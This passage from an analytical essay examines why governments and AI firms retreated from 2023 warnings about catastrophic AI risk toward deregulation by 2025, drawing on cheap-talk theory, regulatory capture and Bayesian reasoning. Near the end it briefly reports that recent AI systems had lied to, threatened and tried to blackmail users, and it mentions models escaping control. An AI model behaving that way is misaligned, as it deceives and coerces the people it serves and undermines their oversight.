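In a passage that Kraus quotes, Vance argued that restricting AI development would paralyse an unusually promising technology. He also warned governments to be suspicious when a large established firm asked for safety regulation, because the regulation might serve the firm rather than the public. Some critics had made the same charge against OpenAI and others in 2023. Vance added that his position did not mean dropping all concerns about safety.

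By then, "AI safety" had acquired a second meaning in American politics. Kraus explains that some Republicans regard it as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called Biden-era censorship. When Vance dismissed AI safety, he was partly dismissing rules about misinformation and bias, which have little to do with engineered pathogens or loss of control.

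The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan partly supports this reading. It recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. It also recommends that officials evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. So the administration still treated some catastrophic risks as serious security concerns.

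The administration was much less willing to impose rules because of these risks. It titled one section of the plan "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and objected in another passage that "too many" international efforts on AI had favoured burdensome rules. The month before, it had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Biden's team had set up the institute to study AI's dangers. The renamed body still tests models, but it now also has a role in trade policy, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

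### Britain

Britain's record looks less like a reversal if the years before 2023 are included. Successive governments had preferred to let existing regulators supervise particular uses of AI as lightly as possible. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), reports that a July 2022 policy paper asked those regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". A year later, the release of ChatGPT had led many people to think this might not be enough.

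Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most powerful models, turned the taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute, and hosted the Bletchley summit. But it did not regulate how companies developed frontier models, so Britain had no binding rules on frontier development to abandon by 2025.

Keir Starmer's Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. That law had still not appeared when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. In January 2025 the government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which the technology minister, Peter Kyle, wrote that Britain should lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI, as we have done on AI safety", which made safety sound already achieved.

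A few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. It kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. Kraus allows that the change could be seen as largely a rebranding. The new name is weak evidence of a retreat on catastrophic risk, because the institute dropped the topics furthest from it. The delayed legislation matters more, since Labour had singled out frontier developers and then passed no law covering them.

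### France and the European Union

France is the clearest case of a government that changed its policy under the same leader. In spring 2022, it proposed extending the EU's draft AI Act to cover general-purpose models, the category that includes ChatGPT's models. The European Commission's original draft had focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices.

About eighteen months later, in November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In a joint paper quoted by Kraus, the three governments argued that the makers of these models should regulate themselves, so that European firms could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". All three had adopted the Bletchley Declaration at the start of that month.

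France was trying to remove rules that its signature at Bletchley in November 2023 suggested it would defend. The two positions did not strictly contradict each other, because the governments at Bletchley had promised cooperation and research and left each country free to choose its own rules. But the case shows that a government's warning reveals little about the laws it will support.

France's AI industry had changed between the two positions. Mistral, a French start-up that builds general-purpose models, raised €105 million in June 2023, and one of its co-founders, a former digital minister, warned that the costs of the AI Act could kill the company. The rules would have applied almost entirely to American firms in 2022, but by late 2023 they would also have applied to a French one. The timing is consistent with France changing its position for strategic reasons, but it does not show what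 President Macron believed about the danger.

The three countries did not get their way. The final AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, imposes binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". Those duties began to apply in August 2025.

In 2025 the European Commission retreated from some of its plans to regulate AI. In February it announced that it would withdraw its AI liability directive, a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act, and the Trump administration lobbied against putting it into effect. In November the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

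High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing credit, so a delay mostly affects protections against discrimination and unfair treatment. The proposal left the duties on frontier models in force. The European Union became more cautious about regulation in general between 2023 and 2025, but after Bletchley it also gained a binding law on frontier AI.

### The G7

In 2018, well before ChatGPT, the G7 leaders issued a common vision for AI that stressed growth and help with "some of our most pressing challenges", while also encouraging industry to deal with safety, bias and misuse. The 2023 warnings interrupted this earlier optimism.

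Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 set up the Hiroshima AI Process and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code asked companies to test for biological threats, invest in cybersecurity and respect intellectual property. It also covered the danger of models copying themselves. In 2024 the members still wrote about both risks and benefits. Pope Francis addressed their summit in Italy that year and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

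The leaders' *Statement on AI for Prosperity*, which the G7 (2025) adopted in Canada in June 2025, does not contain the word "safety". In it, the leaders promise to speed up the use of AI in government, help small firms adopt it and meet AI's demand for electricity. The word "risks" appears only once, in a passage about how poorer countries might miss out on AI and suffer "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution".

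The leaders kept the Hiroshima code but changed their argument for it. They had written it to reduce risks from advanced models, and now they recommended it as a way to make customers confident enough to buy AI. In the annex, under the heading "Unlock AI opportunity through trust-building", they promised to raise awareness of a system through which companies report how they follow the code. The companies' duties under the code stayed the same.

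### Which changes came before the US election

Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November 2024. The table separates changes made before the election from those made after it.

| Date | Change | Before or after the election |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for general-purpose models | Before |
| May 2024 | Leaders in Seoul put innovation and inclusivity beside safety | Before |
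| By autumn 2024 | France plans its AI Action Summit and questions the EU's liability directive | Before |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | After |
| February 2025 | The US and Britain refuse to sign in Paris; Britain renames its institute | After |
| February 2025 | The European Commission announces the withdrawal of the liability directive | After |
| June 2025 | G7 leaders adopt the prosperity statement; the US renames its institute | After |
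| July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | After |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes delays to the AI Act | After |

Most of the visible changes came after the election, but the election didn't necessarily cause all of them. Kraus considers the Trump administration the chief influence but agrees that it cannot explain France's reversal. The liability directive is a mixed case, because the Commission acted after the election on a proposal that France had already begun to question.

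### Safety work that continued

The most lasting product of the summits is probably the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's dangers that Bengio leads. The governments commissioned it at Bletchley. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The full report followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and a second edition in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. So governments kept receiving accounts of severe risks even as they wrote less about them in their declarations.

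The safety institutes also continued to test models together after two of them changed their names. Britain and Canada signed an agreement between their institutes, and Britain held its first official dialogue on AI with China. The United Nations worked towards a scientific panel on AI. Kraus, who lists these efforts, calls them "increasingly the exception rather than the norm".

His article is the fullest survey of the change across governments, but it gives examples rather than a count, and he used to work for a group that campaigned for stricter AI laws. Some of his examples are weaker than others. He sees a sign of fading concern in the end of an agreement on election deepfakes that AI companies made at the Munich Security Conference in 2024. But the companies had written it for that year's elections, so it would have lapsed anyway.

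China adopted the Bletchley warning, did not join the more detailed ministerial statement in Seoul, and then signed in Paris and New Delhi. This record does not show a simple retreat either, since China did not join the texts with the most specific promises on testing and thresholds even in 2023 and 2024, when the Western governments that signed them were most worried. The Paris statement kept China in the talks when the United States and Britain did not sign, but it committed China to very little on catastrophic risk.

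## The case that firms and governments repositioned strategically

On this view, AI firms asked for rules when none were imminent and opposed them once legislators had drafted some. In July 2023, when there was still little to oppose, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern business school already worried that companies would find each specific bill not quite right, as they had with bills on social media (Axios, *Battle brewing over AI licensing*, 2023).

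The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, believes the repositioning was strategic. It points out that Altman took only fifteen months to go from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against California's SB 1047, which the institute considers a minor safety provision.

Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), made the same charge in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They told California's governor that Altman had often called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They argued that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, first to the White House and then at Seoul. The bill mainly added a way to check those promises and punish firms that broke them. A firm that meant to keep its promises would therefore have had little new to do, though it might still have feared lawsuits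 over vague wording.

OpenAI (2024) told the bill's author that it supported federal regulation instead. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that Congress had made clear it would not pass meaningful AI rules, and that waiting for a federal law would therefore mean having no law.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, testified beside Altman in May 2023 and believed him. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) wrote that he probably shouldn't have, because Altman excels at telling people what they want to hear. This judgement of Altman's character is weaker evidence than the overlap between OpenAI's promises and the bill.

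These critics disagree about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. Saunders and Kokotajlo think it could, and they resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to prevent one. They accuse the firms of abandoning a true warning. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, thinks the warning was false. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that it diverted politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms already documented.

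### Why a warning may carry little information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) began the economic theory of cheap talk with a model of an informed speaker and a listener who must act. It showed that the speaker will reveal at best a rough range for what they know, and that the listener learns more when the two want similar things.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the idea with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be happiest in a job that matches her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

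The cases in between matter most for AI. As an illustration, suppose the danger of a new model is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the firm knows the value. The government makes its rules exactly as strict as it expects the danger to be. The firm wants them slightly laxer, by an amount *b* that both sides know.

With *b* = 0.1, the government can't trust an exact figure, because the firm would shade it downwards. But the firm can still credibly say "low" or "high". It says "low" when the danger is below 0.7, and the government responds with a strictness of 0.35, the middle of that range. Above 0.7 the firm says "high", and the government chooses 0.85. At exactly 0.7 the firm wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so that is the point at which it switches. In general:

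switching point = 0.5 + 2*b*

If *b* rises to 0.2, perhaps because rules have become more expensive for the firm, the switching point moves to 0.9. The firm now calls a danger of 0.8 "low", though it would earlier have called it "high", and neither the danger nor the firm's knowledge of it has changed. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the firm's statements carry no information.

Legislators have a harder task than the government in this model because they don't know *b*. They have to judge a firm's warnings while also guessing how far its interests differ from the public's. But the theory doesn't imply that they should ignore executives altogether. Farrell and Rabin argue that statements can be informative even when making them has no direct consequences for the speaker, because a speaker who partly shares the listener's interests will lose something by misleading them.

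### The suspicion that firms wanted licences to keep rivals out

Some critics suspected in 2023 that Altman really wanted licences, for commercial reasons. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a dominant firm can profit from a rule it also has to obey. The firm gains if the rule lets it raise its price by more than the rule adds to the firm's average cost. They noted that a compulsory product standard might shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. This strategy needn't involve initial losses, unlike selling below cost to drive out competitors.

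Suppose a licence costs any AI firm $20 million a year. A company with 10 million customers pays $2 per customer, while a start-up with 100,000 customers pays $200. If enough start-ups leave the market that the large company can charge each customer $3 more a year, it gains $1 per customer from a rule it appears to have accepted as a sacrifice.

Companies in other industries have done something similar. Puller describes how Whirlpool invested heavily in designing efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency standards, to gain an advantage over less innovative rivals.

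A firm that seeks regulation for its own benefit usually needs allies with better motives. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described this kind of alliance in 1983. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold illegal alcohol while the bars were shut. Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that the most successful of these alliances form around a real public concern. In the AI version, researchers who fear extinction are the Baptists and OpenAI is a bootlegger.

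Critics applied this reasoning to Altman's proposal almost immediately. Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the US Should Create AI Licenses* called the proposal a familiar lobbying tactic that would raise barriers to entry. In *The thing about AI I am worried about*, the economist Joshua Gans argued that investors in a start-up would have to allow for the delay and risk of getting a licence under criteria that established firms had helped to write.

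Some critics of licensing did not want less regulation. Sarah Myers West of AI Now told The Verge that a licence might become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let firms carry on as usual without real liability. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called licensing anti-competitive and recommended technical standards and a dedicated regulator instead.

Altman himself raised the problem of regulatory capture at the hearing and said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Six days later, he and his co-founders proposed an exemption for less capable models that would have covered most of them. It would not have covered a start-up that grew large enough to compete with OpenAI, the kind of rival an established firm has most reason to fear.

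The capture theory fits May 2023 better than it fits what came later. A firm that wanted a rule to hold back its rivals should have welcomed a bill that offered one. Some critics say that Altman sought a licence and others say that he never expected one. These are different accusations, though the same people sometimes make both. SB 1047 does not fully settle which is right, because it would have imposed liability rather than a licence, and liability is more expensive for a large company with more to lose.

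A firm can also want the protection of regulation at one time and not at another. Yandle noted that new technology can leave companies "hamstrung by the very rules that protected them". An American licensing requirement would have bound OpenAI but done little to hold back a Chinese rival such as DeepSeek.

### When firms oppose, support or hedge

Meckling (2015) gives a more general account in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, a study of how companies responded to the European Union's plan for trading carbon emissions. He argues that a company's strategy depends on whether it expects to gain or lose from a rule and on how much pressure for regulation it perceives.

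| Pressure to regulate | Firm expects to lose | Firm expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Opposes the rule | Stays out of the debate |
| High | Hedges | Supports the rule |

Firms that hedge support a mild rule in the hope of avoiding a harsher one. This suggests that firms become friendlier to regulation as pressure rises, while AI's critics say that firms became more hostile as rules came closer. Both claims can be true if general pressure to regulate is distinct from the chance that a particular bill will pass.

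Pressure to regulate AI was high in May 2023. Marcus recalls that senators of both parties felt guilty about failing to regulate social media and seemed determined to do better. Vice's reporters suspected that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of rules it considered inevitable, which would make Altman's proposal a hedge. By August 2024, California had a specific bill that the governor could still veto. By May 2025, the pressure in Washington had largely gone, so a firm that expected to lose from regulation had little reason to hedge.

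*Breaking Ranks*, a later study of business coalitions in climate politics, supports this reading. It links united opposition to three conditions: the rule would hurt many firms, it does not look inevitable, and stakeholders, including other companies in the coalition, press members to resist. Companies therefore have most reason to fight a costly rule when it is a serious possibility but they can still defeat it. However, the study concerns carbon emissions, where researchers can use data on a company's power plants to estimate what a rule would cost it. Nobody has comparably good figures for AI firms.

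### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a firm can reverse its position without changing its beliefs. The firm is deciding whether to call publicly for a rule. The call brings goodwill worth *R* = 5 and raises the chance that the rule will pass by *q*. If the rule passes, it costs the firm *C* = 40 but also handicaps rivals, which is worth *D* = 10 to the firm.

gain from calling for the rule = *R* + *q*(*D* − *C*)

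If no bill exists in 2023 and the firm's support barely affects whether one will pass, *q* is small, say 0.05. The gain is 5 + 0.05 × (10 − 40) = 3.5, so the firm calls for the rule. If a bill is later close to passing and the firm's support could decide whether it does, *q* might be 0.4. The gain is then 5 + 0.4 × (10 − 40) = −7, so the firm stops calling for the rule. The gain is positive only when *q* is below 1/6.

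Here *q* measures how much the firm's own words change the odds that a rule passes. It is small when the rule is a remote prospect and also when the rule is certain to pass, because the firm can do little about it by then. Supporting the rule then benefits the firm again, which is one reason that firms under heavy pressure hedge instead of resisting to the end.

So far the firm puts no value on safety. Let *B* be the value to the firm of the safety that the rule would add:

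gain = *R* + *q*(*B* + *D* − *C*)

| Increase in the rule's chance (*q*) | *B* = 0 | *B* = 10 | *B* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +3.5 | +4 | +4.5 |
| 0.4 | −7 | −3 | +1 |

At *q* = 0.05 every version of the firm calls for the rule, so an observer can't tell from its support how much it cares. At *q* = 0.4 support is still worthwhile if *B* is at least 17.5. If the firm withdraws its support at that point, an observer who knows the other numbers can conclude that *B* was below 17.5.

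A reversal therefore puts an upper limit on how much the firm valued the safety it expected from that rule. It does not show that the firm thought AI was safe, because *B* would also be low if the firm believed that the rule would not work, or that a foreign competitor would build the dangerous system anyway. Outsiders don't know *C* or *D* either, and a firm has an incentive to exaggerate what a rule would cost it.

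### Three versions of the accusation

The harshest version of this case is that the warnings of 2023 were insincere. Kayser-Bril notes that Musk and others signed the March 2023 call for a pause in training and that none of them paused. But they had asked all laboratories to pause together. A firm that paused alone would have fallen behind its competitors without making the world much safer, so continuing to train is poor evidence of what the signatories believed.

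Altman's own record also counts against the version in which he invented his fear of AI in 2023 to influence legislators. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed and with no AI law in prospect, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

A second possibility is that the warnings were sincere but firms stood to lose too much by acting on them. In the example, this is the firm with *B* = 10, which values safety but still opposes the rule. This possibility best fits Saunders and Kokotajlo's complaint. They cited Altman's remark that the worst case could be "lights out for all of us" to support their own fears, and they blamed OpenAI for not acting as though it were true.

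Finally, executives may have come to believe what suited them. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to accept welcome arguments quickly and look for flaws in unwelcome ones. An executive whose company would save a great deal of money without regulation, and who hears each week that regulation would hand victory to China, may come to believe it. He would then be sincere when he told senators that strict rules would be disastrous.

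This third case falls between strategic repositioning and changed belief, because the belief really does change, but in response to an incentive. The test that distinguishes it from an honest revision is whether people with the same evidence but different incentives reached the same conclusion. Employees who resigned are one comparison. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had told departing staff to give up the right to criticise it or lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. Those who left and spoke out were worried despite having some financial reason not to be. They are not a random sample, though, because the most worried employees are the most likely to leave.

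The average opinion at a company can also become more relaxed without anyone changing their mind, if the people who fear a catastrophe leave and the rest stay. Saunders and Kokotajlo reported that prominent safety researchers, including some of OpenAI's co-founders, had left the company.

### Governments and other countries' caution

Governments have a similar motive, because each benefits when others are careful. The earlier example of two firms that share the risk of an accident also works for countries, except that investment can move between them. Suppose caution costs a country 10 and saves it and its neighbour 8 each, and that 3 of the 10 is investment that moves to the neighbour if the neighbour's rules are laxer.

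A country that regulates alone ends up 2 worse off, while its neighbour gains 8 in safety and 3 in investment, for a total of 11. If both regulate, the investment stays where it is, and each country gives up 7 but gains 16 in safety, which leaves it 9 better off. Both would prefer that to having no rules, which leaves each at zero. But whatever its neighbour does, a country is 2 better off without rules of its own. It therefore has good reason to warn everyone at a summit and then avoid binding its own industry.

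Abiri writes that US politicians hesitate to impose strict rules unless adversaries make comparable commitments. Chinese officials made a similar choice in July 2023, when they dropped a blanket requirement for advance licences from their draft rules on generative AI. The final rules kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenience may give its firms a short-term advantage. Less than four months after issuing the final rules, China adopted the Bletchley warning.

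In the United States, the emphasis on competition also preceded President Trump's return. In October 2024, twelve days before the election, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that AI Now interprets as presenting the government's role as helping frontier AI firms compete with China.

Kayser-Bril's European example is Ursula von der Leyen, who in September 2023 repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American firms had designed. He adds that within months she pushed to water down much of the AI Act. If so, she had limited success, since the final law placed binding duties on the most capable models.

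Rivalry between countries cannot explain the whole change. Abiri dates the dominance of "arms race" language to 2022, a year before Bletchley, so governments already had this motive when they issued their most alarming statement there. The strategic account therefore requires that something raised the stakes after November 2023. For France, the obvious candidate is Mistral, which had only just become worth protecting. It is harder to name one for the G7 as a whole.

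### Why would a company call its own product deadly?

An obvious objection to the theory is that companies almost never advertise their products as lethal. Kayser-Bril himself notes the contrast with other industries. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking, and decided to call for more research. The nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. If frightening the public were good for business, other industries would presumably have tried it.

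AI firms could warn about AI without driving customers away, partly because the warnings were mostly about products that did not exist yet. Cigarettes harm the people who buy them, but a warning about a future superintelligence gives users little reason to cancel ChatGPT. In 2023, Altman praised OpenAI's existing tools and reserved his warnings for later systems.

A warning can also suggest that a product is very powerful, which may appeal to investors. But if warnings worked well as advertising, we would expect the heads of Google, Microsoft and Meta to have signed the extinction statement, and they did not. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose heads did sign, may have needed the attention more because they were younger and depended on outside money.

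Kayser-Bril argues mainly that the warnings were a diversion. He compares them to Musk's 2013 promotion of the hyperloop, a theoretical transport system, which he says was meant to stop California's plans for high-speed rail. In his view, politicians worried about the end of civilisation would pay less attention to discrimination and would need advice from the only people who understood the new machines. AI Now agrees that existential risk often overshadowed present harms in policy debates. It also notes that Vice President Kamala Harris objected to this in London during the Bletchley summit, saying that existing harms could feel existential to their victims.

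The warnings may well have diverted attention from present harms, but that doesn't show that the companies intended this. Such a plan would have been risky, because it invited governments to regulate the companies' most valuable future products. It would also have failed in Europe, because the AI Act covers present harms as well as the most capable models. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives secretly agreed on a strategy. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

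### What the strategic view predicts

If companies repositioned strategically, their statements should follow the progress of legislation more closely than the results of safety tests. They should move from supporting regulation to opposing it when a proposed rule becomes specific and costly but can still be defeated. They should return to milder support when something worse looks unavoidable. For instance, a company facing fifty different state laws should start to support a single weak federal law.

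If firms repositioned strategically, they should seek weaker rules in private lobbying than in public statements, above all on liability, penalties and the thresholds that decide which models a rule covers. Their positions should also depend on what they stand to lose. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) found that the American firms most exposed to short-term investors opposed climate policy more. If AI firms behave the same way, their resistance to regulation should grow as they take money from investors who want quick returns.

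Internal records would help distinguish the three versions. If the warnings were insincere, the companies' private documents from 2023 should show little fear of catastrophe. If the fear was sincere but cost outweighed it, the documents should still show worry after the speeches became cheerful. If executives persuaded themselves, their private and public views should have relaxed together, without new evidence about the danger to explain the change.

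The strongest evidence against the strategic view would be a company backing a burdensome, binding rule when its support could decide the vote and the rule would not hold back its competitors.

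## The case that beliefs about the risk changed

Anyone who followed AI closely between 2023 and 2025 learned a good deal that they could not have known when Altman first called for AI licensing. On this view, it is unsurprising that some people sincerely revised their opinions in response to the new evidence.

A belief about "AI risk" has at least five parts, and any of them can change while the others stay the same.

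| Part of the belief | What people could have learned in 2023–2025 | Effect on the case for licensing |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm could be | Little about the worst case, but much about AI's economic benefits | Weaker, because delay costs more |
| How soon it could come | Models improved faster than most people expected | Stronger, because there is less time |
| Whether engineering can prevent it | Firms released GPT-4 and similar models widely, and no catastrophe followed | Weaker |
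| Whether a given rule would help | The EU's AI Act showed what compliance might involve | Weaker, if the burden looked heavy |
| What rivals will do if one holds back | DeepSeek came close to the best American models | Weaker for a national licence, possibly stronger for an international one |

An example with invented numbers shows how these parts combine. A supporter of licensing puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent if nobody takes precautions. She expects engineers to prevent half of that danger. She thinks a licence would prevent 40 per cent of the rest if it bound everyone, but expects it to bind only the firms responsible for 80 per cent of the danger.

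benefit of the licence = 10% × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6 percentage points

Regulators then disappoint her, and she lowers the 40 per cent to 20. Foreign laboratories also catch up, so licensing would now cover only half of the danger. Its benefit falls to 0.5 points, less than a third of what it was, although she thinks AI is as dangerous as before. If she values the progress lost to licensing at 1 point, both her earlier support and her present opposition are justified.

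### How bad and how soon

There is little sign that OpenAI came to think the worst case was milder. Its March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* described possible harms ranging up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". In an interview at the TED conference on 11 April 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman mentioned bioterrorism, cyberattacks and self-improving models that escape control, and said there were "big risks there". He also said his thinking about where the risks would appear had "evolved", but didn't explain how.

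The benefits, though, had become much easier to see. By the summer of 2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion a year in recurring revenue, and Anthropic was reportedly earning over $333 million a month, according to Kraus. Someone who weighs benefits against dangers can sincerely want fewer restrictions once the benefits look larger. But the revenue also gave the firms more to lose from regulation, so it supports the strategic explanation equally well.

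Beliefs about timing shifted toward an earlier AGI while the firms' rhetoric became less cautious. In his 2025 testimony, Altman recalled that Greg Brockman had told the Senate in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. By 2025 OpenAI expected it before January 2029. In early 2023, OpenAI wrote in its strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI and would "operate as if these risks are existential". By that standard, expecting AGI sooner was a reason for more caution.

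OpenAI did revise its view of how abruptly AGI would arrive. In the March 2025 post, the company wrote that it used to expect a "discontinuous moment" when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress comes in a single jump, engineers can learn little about the dangerous model from today's models, so the safest course is to treat even weak models with great caution. If progress is gradual, engineers learn from each release how to make the next model safer. In that case, OpenAI wrote, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

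This is OpenAI's clearest account of a changed belief, but it's vague about speed. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, called the message about pace confusing. Gradual progress can still be very fast. A capability that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year without a sudden jump.

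A more serious problem is that OpenAI had adopted gradual release before Altman asked the Senate for licences, so this change can't explain why he later stopped asking. OpenAI's example of its old approach was GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. The early 2023 strategy statement already referred to the company's "plans around continuous deployment".

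Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, which looks a lot like the approach it said it had learned since.

### What two quiet years could teach

Some early fears about language models look exaggerated in hindsight. Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (June 2024) that anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20 and that much larger models were openly available.

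Altman described similar lessons about ChatGPT. In *Senate Hearing 119-143*, the official transcript of the May 2025 U.S. Senate hearing, he said OpenAI had worried that its models' factual errors "would cause a bunch of problems", but that users had learned when to rely on them. At TED he said the company had relaxed its limits on offensive images partly because it could not point to any real-world harm. In both cases he explained why OpenAI now worried less about a particular harm. But a firm can correct everyday harms like these after they happen, and it may not have that chance after a catastrophe.

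Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much two quiet years should reduce the larger fear. The numbers here are only illustrative. In 2023 someone gives a 10 per cent chance to the claim that unlicensed models of 2023–2025 are catastrophically dangerous. If she is right, the chance of getting through two years without a catastrophe is 50 per cent. If she is wrong, it is 100 per cent. After two quiet years, her belief should be:

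(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 1.00) = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5%

She also gives a 10 per cent chance to the separate claim that superintelligent systems built later will be dangerous. Even if that is true, two quiet years were very likely, say 95 per cent, because nobody had built those systems yet.

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1.00) = 0.095 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 9.5%

The same two years halve the first fear but barely reduce the second. To halve the second too, she would have had to believe in 2023 that, if superintelligence was dangerous at all, a catastrophe by the end of 2025 was slightly more likely than not, and the leaders of the AI firms never claimed anything like that.

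The licensing proposals of 2023 were mostly about later systems. Altman defended OpenAI's existing tools at the time and had in effect predicted two quiet years, so when those years were quiet, he had little reason to change his mind.

The best answer to this objection relies on OpenAI's belief in gradual progress. If danger grows gradually, small accidents should come before serious danger, so their absence is some evidence against it. Suppose the chance of seeing so few accidents is only 70 per cent if later systems will be dangerous. The second belief then falls from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent, a real change but hardly enough to turn a supporter of licensing into an opponent.

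Others doubt that we can learn even this much from early models. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* considers the possibility that AI is harmless until some specific point, in which case safe chatbots would be weak evidence about their successors. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argued that safety measures can stop working from one model to the next, and that anyone who waits for visible harm while AI improves exponentially will respond too late. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, made much the same point to Altman in April 2025, after Altman cited OpenAI's safety record. Altman agreed that the stakes would rise, but said firms learn to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are still low.

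Anyone who treats small accidents as evidence must also count the ones that happened. Astral Codex Ten noted that recent AIs had lied to users, threatened them and tried to blackmail them. In March 2025, OpenAI warned against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that ordinary training will produce AI that does what people want. It believed that more intelligent AI could help make superintelligence safe, but acknowledged that this was "not yet proven".

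### What speakers said had changed their minds

At TED, Anderson asked Altman whether he still believed in an agency that would license AI. Altman answered, "I have learned more about how the government works," and said that licensing wasn't quite the right proposal. Four weeks later he gave the Senate almost the same explanation, this time saying he had learned about "the world". He didn't say on either occasion what he had learned.

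His other answers suggest that he had changed his mind about the rule more than about the danger. He told Anderson that very advanced models still needed external safety testing, perhaps under a framework that the companies designed. He also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient. In written answers after the hearing, he confirmed that OpenAI remained committed to the promises it had made in Seoul.

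Altman came closest to giving a reason when a senator asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said it had become something of a joke at OpenAI to announce a great new product and add that it was "not available in the EU", where a long process before release could leave users months behind. That is a sensible reason to dislike slow approvals, but the delays he described were probably due more to other European laws, such as those on data protection, than to the AI Act. The Act doesn't require official approval before a firm releases a general-purpose model, and its duties for such models had not yet begun to apply.

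Altman also told the senators that he was nervous about governments setting standards before the industry had worked out what they should be. An agency that can't reliably tell a dangerous model from a safe one has to guess or delay its decisions. But tests for dangerous models were even less developed in 2023, when he proposed the agency and struggled to say which capabilities should need a licence.

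Microsoft's Brad Smith explained his company's change even less. In 2023 Microsoft supported licences for the most capable models, but at the 2025 hearing Smith warned that pre-approval requirements "would really slow innovation". Later in the hearing, he said the federal government could usefully take the lead on "pre-release reviews". He may have objected mainly to approval by individual states.

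Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2 and later helped found Anthropic, gave fuller reasons. In the 2024 essay that Willison discusses, he observed that people can be right about a danger and wrong about when it will arrive. He had come to prefer a few modest policies that would be useful in any future over plans built around one confident forecast. He also worried that governments rarely give up powers they have gained. The following year, in *Import AI 410*, Clark called it "very difficult" to make policy out of a belief that AI could end the world. He still took the danger seriously, but he had changed his mind about rules.

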